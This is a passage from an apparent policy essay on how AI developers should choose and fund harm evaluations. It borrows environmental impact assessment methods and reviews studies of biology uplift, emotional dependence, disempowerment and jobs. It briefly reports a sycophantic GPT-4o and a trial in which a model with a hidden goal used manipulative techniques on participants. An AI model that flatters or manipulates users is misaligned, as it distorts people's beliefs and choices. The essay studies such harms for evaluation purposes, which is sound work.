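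Still, the companies don't have complete control over scope. Anthropic engages outside testers under a compliance framework it wrote to meet California law and the EU's Code of Practice, which specify some of the risks it has to consider. METR's access has also grown. Its summary for Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) refers readers to a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published four days earlier and based on much more internal information. Because the subject was again AI research, METR could examine that risk more deeply but could not decide that another one mattered more.

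Crowding is the least visible fault in these cards. Anthropic spends about 40 pages on capabilities, including many benchmark results that mainly help customers compare products, but its four-page summary starts with catastrophic risks. OpenAI opens with seven main findings, starting with Astra reaching the highest cyber threshold. The detailed assessment of OpenAI's most serious risk categories didn't begin until page 71 of the Astra card, but it comes near the front of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November.

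Some readers want more detail. thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, a review of an earlier OpenAI card, called the card "stingy" beside the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. A longer card may well help specialists, as long as everybody else can find the main results and see what's missing.

### Where the comparison with EIA fails

Question 4 is harder for an AI company than for a mining company, which can find out who lives near its site. Even when an environmental assessment draws the site boundary too narrowly, a critic can point to the river downstream or the range of a particular whale. A general-purpose model has no site, and people may use it in a hospital in Leeds and a law office in Lagos without the developer knowing much about either.

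Unlike a railway, a model has no fixed use either. Anthropic sells one model in two forms with different safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and by 29 September had added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on it. Someone who assessed Astra as a chatbot at the beginning of the month would have missed the effects of an agent working unattended all day. Developers can't fairly be expected to list every use in advance, but they can study the common ones and look again when they launch a product that changes how people use the model.

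Assessors also compare a project with a baseline, normally what would happen to the area without it. For a chatbot, the baseline could be the previous version, a competitor's model or no chatbot at all. If a new model gives bad answers in 3% of conversations about suicide and the previous one did so in 4%, the new model is better than the old one. Whether it is better than no chatbot depends on how many of those people would otherwise have phoned a helpline and how many would have told nobody. System cards rarely attempt the comparison with no chatbot, and a developer couldn't make it from test results alone.

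The lack of a baseline is a problem even for well-studied risks. Google describes its estimates of the harm from AI-assisted weapons as highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are so scarce. It still makes rough estimates to decide which scenarios to prioritize. The same approach would work for many harms that the two cards leave out.

Finally, models change much faster than mines or railways, so a full impact assessment of each version would be out of date before anyone finished it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI published the Astra and GPT-6.2 cards 11 weeks apart, and between them it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two related models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about a third. METR made its observations on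 Mythos 5.2 almost seven weeks before the model's release.

A developer can quickly retrain or withdraw a model found to be harmful, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o, whereas a motorway that has isolated a neighbourhood is hard to move. Missing an effect before release therefore does less harm if somebody is looking for it afterwards and the damage is reversible. A developer could also study a slow effect such as dependence once for a whole family of models, then report in each new system card any reason to think the answer has changed.

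## Choosing harms to evaluate before choosing methods

If an evaluation team discusses harms and tests in the same meeting, someone will soon point out that loss of skill would take two years to study. The team may then drop it without ever deciding how much it matters. Five steps, taken in a fixed order, make this less likely:

1. List candidate harms from independent sources: a taxonomy, incident records and the people the model affects.
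2. Draw the pathway from the model's behaviour to each harm.
3. Score each harm's severity, reach, reversibility and likelihood as ranges, before anyone discusses methods.
4. Estimate what a study of each harm would cost and how much uncertainty it would resolve.
5. Spend the budget on the studies that resolve the most, weighted by harm, for what they cost.

OpenAI's five criteria, by contrast, make measurability a condition of entry.

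### Listing the candidates

Companies' published rules include little about looking for new harms. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores cover written promises, and a company may do more than it promises.

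According to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's teams tried to anticipate harms and also monitored real incidents. Monitoring of earlier releases suggested, for instance, that users would ask about medical topics and employment. The company then chose what to test first based partly on internal priorities and outside commitments, such as a pledge to the White House.

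Evaluators can quickly find gaps in their coverage by checking it against an existing list. *Using Sustainable Development Goals to develop EIA scoping practices* (2021) compared five Danish environmental impact reports with the United Nations' development goals, which have 169 detailed targets. The researchers judged 41 targets relevant to individual projects in Denmark. The reports covered topics related to 30 of them but missed the other 11. Five reports can't represent a whole country's practice, but the comparison gave assessors specific topics to consider. An AI developer could similarly compare its evaluations with the 24 subdomains that Saeri and colleagues used.

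Incident records can confirm that a harm happens but are less useful for finding slow harms. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, used five expert guides to list harms to children, then searched two incident databases for harms the guides had missed. About 250 incidents matched the search terms and 90 were relevant, but most of those fell into categories already on the list. Kong says this is because reported incidents are often extreme cases.

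The same bias can carry over into the tests. Kong used 13 incidents from education to generate 65 unsafe prompts, of which 37 were about cheating and 12 about a lack of critical thinking. A teacher can catch a pupil cheating on a particular day, but there is no single moment when a pupil stops thinking critically.

People who live with a technology can describe harms that never become incidents. *Particip-AI* (2024) presents a survey in which members of the public imagine a use of AI, describe the harm it might do if it failed or someone misused it, name the groups it would affect most and rate the scale of the impact. They also consider the harm that might follow from not developing it. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) argues that people's knowledge of their own situations fills blind spots in expert assessments. A care worker might notice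 that residents have phoned their families less since they got a chatbot. Some suggestions will be vague or far-fetched, but the team can deal with those when it scores them.

### What scoping tools add

Assessors can use a checklist to consider harms one at a time. A grid works better for harms that arise when a particular feature affects a particular part of people's lives.

The best-known grid is the Leopold matrix, which *A Procedure for Evaluating Environmental Impact* (Leopold, Clarke and colleagues, 1971) introduced for the first American impact statements. It has 100 kinds of action along the top and 88 environmental conditions down the side, which makes 8,800 combinations. Assessors mark the cells that matter for their project, and early trials suggested a project would usually have 25 to 50. They then score each marked cell from 1 to 10 for magnitude, which is the extent of the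 change, and again for importance, which is how much the change matters in that place. A new bridge might cause enough riverbank erosion to score 6 for magnitude but only 1 or 2 for importance if the river already carries plenty of sediment without trouble.

Leopold and colleagues scored the magnitude and importance of each environmental impact separately because facts can settle much of the magnitude, while importance depends on the assessor's values. They also warned that no two cells in a matrix of these scores are strictly comparable, so adding up the numbers would be a mistake.

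An AI team could draw a grid with features such as long-term memory, voice and browser control on one axis, and parts of life such as skills, friendships and savings on the other. Ten features and 12 parts of life make 120 cells, which the team could go through in an afternoon. A team that had thought of memory only as a privacy risk might think of dependence when it reached the cell for memory and friendship.

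The matrix is weaker on indirect effects, because Leopold and colleagues told assessors to concentrate on first-order effects to avoid counting the same damage twice. A pathway diagram shows later effects too. A diagram for loss of skill might start with a model writing complete first drafts, so that junior analysts stop writing their own, get less practice, and after two years can't recognise a bad analysis when the model produces one. Critics can challenge each link separately. If firms still make juniors write their own drafts, the pathway stops there and the likelihood score should fall.

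Engineers have a more formal version called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), in which analysts link each scenario to the hazards and losses it could lead to. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that a team can use it to work towards full coverage or only to study hazards it has already chosen. The selective version takes less work, but it won't identify new hazards to evaluate.

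Scenarios, short accounts of how events might unfold for particular people, supply the circumstances that a diagram omits. Their value depends on who writes them, because if experts write every scenario, everyone else can only react to futures that experts have already imagined. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) identified 56 papers that involved participants in some way. In one group of 21, experts wrote the scenarios alone in 19 cases and shared the writing in two. Another group of 17 was more balanced: experts wrote the scenarios in five cases, non-experts in five, and both in seven.

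### A method for selecting determinants of health

These tools produce candidates but don't rank them. *Prioritizing Health* (McCallum, Ollson and Stefanovic, 2016) reviewed ten scoping tools for health impact assessment and found that none had a clear, systematic way to decide which determinants of health, such as income or air quality, to include. Six had no process for focusing on the most significant effects. The other four mentioned the need to set priorities but didn't explain how.

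McCallum and colleagues built their own tool, a spreadsheet with more than 70 determinants. The user rates the likely impact of a project on each one, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the level of public concern, from very low to very high. The two ratings together give a priority from 1 to 5. McCallum and colleagues abandoned an earlier version with 35 separate ranks because they couldn't justify putting one rank above the next.

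The spreadsheet deals with missing data in a way that AI evaluators could copy. Each determinant gets a letter from A (substantial data) to D (none), which doesn't affect its priority. A serious effect with no data therefore stays near the top of the list, and the assessor uses the letter to decide how fully to discuss the uncertainty. Users can move a determinant up or down for reasons such as fairness if they explain the change.

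The user enters costs only after that, then works down the list until the money runs out. In an invented example, the full list cost $7,000 more than the budget, so the team would have to find more money or justify leaving out the lowest priorities.

McCallum and colleagues had not yet tested the tool on real projects. They also say at one point that a lack of data can justify excluding a determinant, which would bring back the bias that the separate letter prevents. An AI team should copy the letter and ignore that exception.

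### Scoring harms as ranges

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is non-binding guidance on assessing AI systems' effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It uses almost the same four scores: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and for how long), reversibility and probability. Assessors make a first estimate of all four early on, and the results help determine how much further work the system needs.

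Raters should write down their scores privately before comparing them. The survey by Saeri and colleagues shows that this is feasible without mentioning tests. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how severe each risk was, who was vulnerable, who was responsible and which risks worried them most. To rate severity, each expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

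MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the survey results, shows how to reduce such a distribution to a single number. In its example, a risk has a 20% chance of doing negligible harm (1 point), a 30% chance of minor harm (2 points), a 30% chance of substantial harm (3 points), a 15% chance of severe harm (4 points), and a 5% chance of catastrophic harm (5 points). Weighting the points by these chances gives an expected severity of 2.55.

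But a risk with a 45% chance of being minor and a 55% chance of being substantial also scores 2.55. On the survey's scale, "substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties and "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths. If all the harm were physical, the first risk would have an expected toll of at least 50,000, and the second at most about 54. They get the same score because the levels go up in equal steps while the harm they represent does not. A team that intends to multiply its scores therefore needs estimates in units such as people harmed or money lost, or at least points defined so that 40 means twice as much harm as 20.

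Ranges also show how quickly uncertainty grows when estimates are multiplied. Suppose raters think a harm has a 10% to 30% chance of occurring, would affect 1 to 3 million people and would cost each of them £100 to £300. Multiplying the low ends gives an expected cost of £10 million, and multiplying the high ends gives £270 million. Each estimate spans only a factor of three, but the result spans a factor of 27. The extremes are unlikely to coincide unless the same mistake affects all three estimates, so the plausible range is probably narrower.

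### Estimating what a study would cost and resolve

Once the harm scores are fixed, people who know the methods can join the discussion. They should estimate how much a study would reduce uncertainty about the harm itself, not about the test score. For example, if raters put the harm from emotional dependence between 10 and 50 points, a study that would probably narrow that 40-point range to 28 points would resolve 30% of the uncertainty.

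*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) followed workshops convened by the European Union's AI Office on how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand. Mougan and colleagues consider an evaluation informative if it reflects real conditions, detects meaningful changes in a model's performance, relates closely to the risk in question and follows sound measurement practice. A benchmark on which every model already scores 99% does not meet the second criterion, so it should get a small share of the testing effort even though it produces a precise number.

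The burdens they consider include the work of developing an evaluation, the computing power, time and staff needed to run it, and the disruption to the company and its users. They admit that nobody has a settled way to weigh these burdens against the information gained.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. One of their examples is HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the section of code that contains a security flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. Success is only weak evidence of danger, so the evaluator could then move on to BountyBench, which is closer to security experts' work, or to CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the most.

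This works for hacking because the easy task is a simplified version of the hard one. Slow harms often have no similar series of easier and harder tasks. A chatbot that behaves perfectly in a ten-minute test could still make someone dependent on it over a year, so a good result on the short test doesn't justify skipping a longer one.

### Spending a budget of eight

Suppose a developer has a budget of 8 units and six harms it could evaluate. One is sameness of opinion, in which people's views converge because they all consult the same model. All the numbers are invented. The value of a study is the expected harm multiplied by the share of uncertainty the study would resolve.

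| Harm | Expected harm | Share resolved | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyber misuse | 40 | 0.6 | 3 | 24 | 8 |
| Stereotyped replies | 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Toxic replies | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Emotional dependence | 30 | 0.3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Loss of skill | 35 | 0.15 | 4 | 5.25 | 1.3 |
| Sameness of opinion | 25 | 0.1 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The developer could spend the budget by any of three rules.

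| Rule | Studies funded | Spent | Total value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Admit only harms with a share of at least 0.5 | Cyber misuse, stereotyped replies, toxic replies | 5 | 36.5 |
| Take the largest harms that fit | Cyber misuse, loss of skill, stereotyped replies | 8 | 37.25 |
| Rank by value per unit of cost | Cyber misuse, stereotyped replies, toxic replies, emotional dependence | 8 | 45.5 |

A minimum share makes measurability a condition for including a harm. In this example, it leaves 3 units unspent, exactly enough to study emotional dependence, which is six times as harmful as toxic replies. A real team would probably spend the leftover money on more tests of the three harms it had already included.

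Studying the largest harms first ignores measurability. This resembles how McCallum and colleagues spend a budget. Here, it would put half the money into a study of lost skills that would leave 85% of the uncertainty in place. Ranking by value per unit of cost does best because it weights each harm by how measurable it is. Emotional dependence drops from third by harm to fourth by value for money, but it still gets a study.

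Lowering the bar isn't enough, because no fixed bar accounts for the size of the expected harm. A bar of 0.3 would have produced the same four studies here. But if the expected harm from loss of skill were 350 instead of 35, even the weak study would have a value of 52.5, more than the four chosen studies combined, and a bar of 0.3 would still exclude it.

It makes sense to set a minimum standard for tests that can halt a release. A study that resolves 30% of the uncertainty wouldn't meet that standard, but it can still be worth running. However, executives may read an inconclusive result as an all-clear, and a weak study could then leave them worse informed than no study.

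Some experimental evidence supports allocating tests by expected consequences. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that shifts trials towards the scenarios in which an AI agent seems most likely to fail in ways that matter. With 6% of the trials in the full set, it recovered 86% of what a perfectly informed tester could have found, and 3.5 times as much as spreading the same number of trials evenly. However, the method chose only among scenarios that somebody had already written and that it could score. The result therefore supports weighting tests by consequence, but it doesn't show how much effort a developer should put into harms that nobody has yet turned into scenarios.

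### When a better method is worth funding

If researchers could study loss of skill in a way that resolved 0.5 of the uncertainty instead of 0.15, at the same cost, the study's value would rise from 5.25 to 17.5. Its value per unit of cost would rise from 1.3 to 4.4, putting it above emotional dependence, at 3, and almost level with toxic replies.

Working down the new ranking would still leave out the study of loss of skill, because it costs 4 units and the developer would have only 3 left after cyber misuse, stereotyped replies and toxic replies. The developer would do better to fund loss of skill instead of toxic replies and emotional dependence, for a total value of 49.5. Ranking by value per unit of cost is a good shortcut, but when each study is a large part of the budget, the team should compare whole combinations, and six harms have only 64.

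The new method starts to change the choice once it resolves about 39% of the uncertainty, because a study of loss of skill is then worth more than the two studies it would displace. Funders can use that figure as a target when they pay for work on the method. A suite that excludes hard-to-measure harms gives researchers little reason to improve the methods, because a study that went from resolving 15% of the uncertainty to 40% would still fall below the 50% needed for inclusion.

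Cost can change the ranking too. If loss of skill depends mainly on people's habits, one study might remain relevant for four releases, so its cost would be only 1 unit per release. Even the weak study would then have a value of 5.25 per unit of cost, higher than the test for toxic replies, which the developer has to repeat for every model.

### Scores for diffuse harms are guesses

Nobody can say with much confidence why loss of skill should score 35 rather than 20 or 70. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity thresholds may be easier to imagine for security risks than for gradual social and economic changes, which could systematically affect the scores. Even a concrete threshold was partly arbitrary. After a pilot, they raised the lower limit for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a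 year. This left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss is neither severe nor catastrophic.

A team can find out how much a guess matters by halving each harm score in turn.

| Harm score halved | Value per unit of cost | Position in the ranking |
|---|---:|---|
| Cyber misuse, 40 to 20 | 4 | Joint first to third |
| Stereotyped replies, 10 to 5 | 4 | Joint first to third |
| Toxic replies, 5 to 2.5 | 2.25 | Third to fourth, behind emotional dependence |
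| Emotional dependence, 30 to 15 | 1.5 | Stays fourth |
| Loss of skill, 35 to 17.5 | 0.7 | Stays fifth |
| Sameness of opinion, 25 to 12.5 | 0.3 | Stays sixth |

The order changes in three cases, but the top four studies are the same every time. For this purpose, the developer therefore doesn't need to settle whether cyber misuse should get 40 or 20.

The choice is less secure if the study of loss of skill uses the better method. Halving the harm score for loss of skill would cut the study's value from 17.5 to 8.75 and make the original four studies the best combination again. A funder would want a firmer estimate of the harm before paying for the new method.

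Larger errors could also change the original choice. With the weak method, loss of skill would be included in the suite if its expected harm exceeded 90, about 2.6 times its score in the table. Errors that large are quite possible, since the experts' estimates in the survey agree with those of forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. If the raters' estimates ranged from 10 to 100, the team should report that the top of the range would change the suite, and perhaps do some brief preliminary research to narrow the range.

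So the objection justifies distrusting small differences between scores, but not leaving diffuse harms unscored. An unscored harm gets no funding, just as if the team had scored it at zero.

### Risk matrices can misrank

Many organisations combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a coloured table that might, for example, rate a "frequent" and "critical" hazard as "high" risk. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random.

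*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox and others about two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. The small spill would be rated negligible in severity and a medium risk overall, while the large one would be rated a high risk. Yet the small spills add up to 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much fuel as the large one.

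Diffuse harms are like the small spill. A chatbot that slightly weakens the judgement of 50 million people would get a low severity rating for each person, and a matrix doesn't add up the harm across people. Multiplying severity by reach avoids this error, which is another reason to score in real quantities. It doesn't remove the subjectivity that Cox also criticises, since two users can give the same hazard opposite ratings. The priority table that McCallum and colleagues use is also a matrix, so an AI team that borrows their approach should keep the separate treatment of missing data but replace the bands with estimated ranges wherever it can.

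### Whoever chooses the list shapes the result

A borrowed list reflects the choices of whoever wrote it, and shortening it involves further choices. Before comparing the Danish reports with the development goals, the researchers removed targets that seemed too strategic for a single project or irrelevant to Denmark. This eliminated every target under four goals, including the goals on gender equality and reducing inequality, so the 11 gaps they found couldn't include either subject. They describe their selection as an interpretation, and another team might have kept some of those targets.

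The choice of raters also matters. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America and 68% were men. They judged users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but the panel consisted of people with professional or research experience of those risks. Some may also use chatbots heavily, but the survey didn't recruit anyone for that reason.

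How a team divides up the list of harms can also change the ranking. Suppose the team splits emotional dependence into dependence among teenagers and dependence among adults, each with an expected harm of 15 and each needing its own study at a cost of 3. The value per unit of cost falls from 3 to 1.5 for both, and the developer can afford only one of them, even though the total harm is the same. Someone who wanted to keep dependence out of a suite could make that more likely by insisting on finer categories.

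A team can't remove this influence, but it can test for it. Two groups, one made up of people the model affects, could each list and score harms before seeing the other's list. If both rankings lead to the same studies, the choice of group made little difference. If only one group puts dependence in the suite, the team can check the pathways to see whether the groups disagree about the facts, such as how many people use the chatbot every night, or about how much loneliness matters. More research could settle a disagreement about the facts, but a disagreement about values needs a decision from someone with the authority to make it, who may not be on the evaluation staff.

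## Gathering evidence on harms that a benchmark cannot capture

A team that has set aside money to study emotional dependence still needs a method. The best one depends on what makes the harm hard to measure. The time available also matters, since Anthropic and OpenAI released major models only ten or eleven weeks apart in autumn 2026.

| Why the harm is hard to measure | Method | Time the study took | Who holds the data | Decision it could change |
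|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is too dangerous to observe, but people can try a safer substitute | Laboratory trial | Eight weeks, plus six months to publication | The research team | How far to trust biology benchmarks |
| Definitions disagree on whether the method or the result is harmful | Trial of conversations with a model | One session per participant | Whoever runs the trial | Whether a model crosses a manipulation threshold |
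| Outsiders can't see how people use the model | Analysis of real conversations | One week of conversations | The developer | How to train the next model |
| The harm builds up slowly in one person | Trial with repeated surveys | Four weeks | The researchers and the developer | Product features, such as voices and break reminders |
| The harm is spread over many people and products | Population records | Years of records, with new results in about two months | Payroll firms and public databases | Government policy on jobs and training |
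| Nobody can observe the outcome at all | Structured expert judgement | Weeks or months | The organisers of the panel | Which risks to study or guard against first |

### Trials with people

Researchers can test novices on some of the laboratory skills needed to start a pandemic, though they cannot ask them to start one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic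 sequence.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Leading models had already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, so anyone relying on benchmark scores alone would have expected a much larger effect. Hong and colleagues think novices may struggle to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

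The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

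The trial was also expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours of paid time in total. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while the trial was running, and the results came out almost six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that current models could do. The gap between benchmark scores and what novices achieve may persist after these models are replaced, though newer tools could narrow it.

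*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical power, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. A descriptive study needs fewer people and could capture the partial progress that a pass rate misses. However, a company whose safety framework sets a threshold does have to make a yes-or-no decision, and it needs to know how large an effect its study could have missed.

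Trials of manipulation can be much quicker. Akbulut and colleagues recruited people through online work platforms, and those assigned to the model exchanged at least five messages with it. US participants in the policy task received a guaranteed $3 bonus, which they could keep or donate. Paying that to all 10,101 participants would cost about $30,000, before wages and staff time. A developer, or an outsider with access to the model, could run a smaller version before each release.

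In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had told it to use such techniques, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds or behaviour. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion, although these are only correlations.

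The results also depend on the comparison group. In the health task, that group read unusually persuasive cards presented as reviews from focus groups, which may partly explain why the model seemed least effective on health. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer can't assume that a reassuring result in one country applies in another.

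### Following people for four weeks

A single session is too short to show emotional dependence. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

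For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but these advantages disappeared with heavier use. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day also ended up lonelier and more dependent, even after the researchers accounted for their initial scores. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so people may have chatted more because they were becoming lonelier.

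The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain the drop. The trial therefore can't establish whether ChatGPT makes people lonely, though it can help a company choose between voices.

The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. After the first week, the average score for dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. So the trial probably included few people who talk to a chatbot all evening, who may be at greatest risk. A four-week trial fits between two releases if the researchers have recruited people in advance, but a year-long trial would not.

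### From disempowerment to 0.076%

Developers also hold records of millions of conversations that outsiders can't see. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to study disempowerment, in which people lose control over their own beliefs and choices. They explain each step from this broad concept to a score:

1. They were interested in all forms of disempowerment, including the possibility that humanity gradually loses its influence over the economy and culture.
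2. Privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, so they narrowed the concept to one person in one situation. Someone is disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own or their actions don't fit their values.
3. A conversation rarely reveals someone's true values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment instead.
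4. They defined four levels, from none to severe, for each of the three types. For example, confirming a user's delusion counts as severe potential to distort reality.
5. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest.
6. The larger model found severe potential to distort reality in 0.076% of conversations, the highest severe rate of the three types.

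Every step has a good reason, but the final number covers much less than the original concept. Loss of skill doesn't count unless it affects someone's ability to see the world accurately or act on their values. Dependence counts only as a factor that makes disempowerment more likely. A person who asks Claude to make every decision for a year might raise no concern in any one conversation, and the study didn't follow people across conversations.

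The score can also overstate the harm, because it measures the potential for harm, whether or not harm occurs. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's influence over a patient, which may do no harm. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

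The 0.076% figure is a share of conversations, so it also doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week. If severe cases occurred at random, about a third of users would have at least one in a year. If the same users had them in every conversation, fewer than one user in a thousand would be affected.

The ratings are approximate. Claude came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all except the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

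The comparisons within the study are more useful than the headline figure. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software. In a separate sample, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential more often than average. Anthropic could use that finding when it trains its next model, especially given OpenAI's experience with sycophancy. The study needed no new participants, and other companies can use its published instructions to rate their own conversations, but outsiders can't check the Claude results without Anthropic's help.

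### Records of whole populations

Some harms come from many products at once, so no developer's records would show them in full. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data on millions of US workers from ADP, a payroll company. They found no widespread job losses across the economy up to June 2026. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

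The 19% gap is relative to employment in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 105 in the less exposed jobs, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 85, and part of the gap would come from growth in the less exposed jobs.

Other economic changes might also have affected the exposed occupations more than others. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, although the researchers had controlled for other economic shocks. The gap has widened steadily since then, which makes a brief shock a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a longer slump in certain industries.

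Payroll records already exist, so a study that uses them can cover millions of people without recruiting any. But the records can't separate the effects of Claude from those of ChatGPT, and they show whether people have jobs without showing whether they are learning anything. A government could decide to pay for apprenticeships because of the findings, but the findings would give OpenAI little reason to delay a particular model.

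Researchers can study the diversity of ideas in a similar way. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analyses 41.3 million research papers from several eras of AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations, but their work collectively covered a narrower range of subjects and moved towards areas that already had the most data. A test of one scientist using one model could miss the narrowing and find only benefits. Ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, which would explain some of their higher output and citations.

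### Asking experts when there is nothing to observe

For a harm such as power centralisation, there may be no trial to run and no record to search. The main option is then structured expert judgement, whose methods *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes as standard in high-stakes fields. Saeri and colleagues used one of these, the Delphi method, for their survey. They also asked experts to rate each risk a second time, assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Comparing the two ratings suggests where those efforts would help most.

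*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a more detailed procedure. Experts study a model of how the harm could happen, then make their own estimates and write down their reasons. The organisers summarise the answers and lead a discussion of the disagreements. The experts then estimate again, but they don't have to agree. For each number, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range, which helps reduce overconfidence.

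Gathering estimates from experts can take a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of a single ransomware scenario with ten risk factors and five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates, in at least two rounds, over weeks or months. Few people understand both AI development and a particular field of risk, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, though some participants noted that good general forecasters can do as well as specialists on certain questions. Using AI models in place of experts would take less work, but *Scalable Delphi* cites an earlier study in which the models' ratings matched people's only moderately well.

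The biology trial provides a rare check on such forecasts. In a companion study, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. That would have been about 21 people with AI and nine without, but the actual numbers were four and five. The trial was too small to rule out the predicted ratio between the groups, but the forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. They were predicting the results of an eight-week exercise with clear rules, so estimates of who will hold power in five years should have even wider ranges, though they can still help a team decide what to investigate first.

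### How a new measure can mislead

A measure can gradually replace the harm it was meant to track. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would test new models for emotional reliance. OpenAI was concerned about people who become exclusively attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week.

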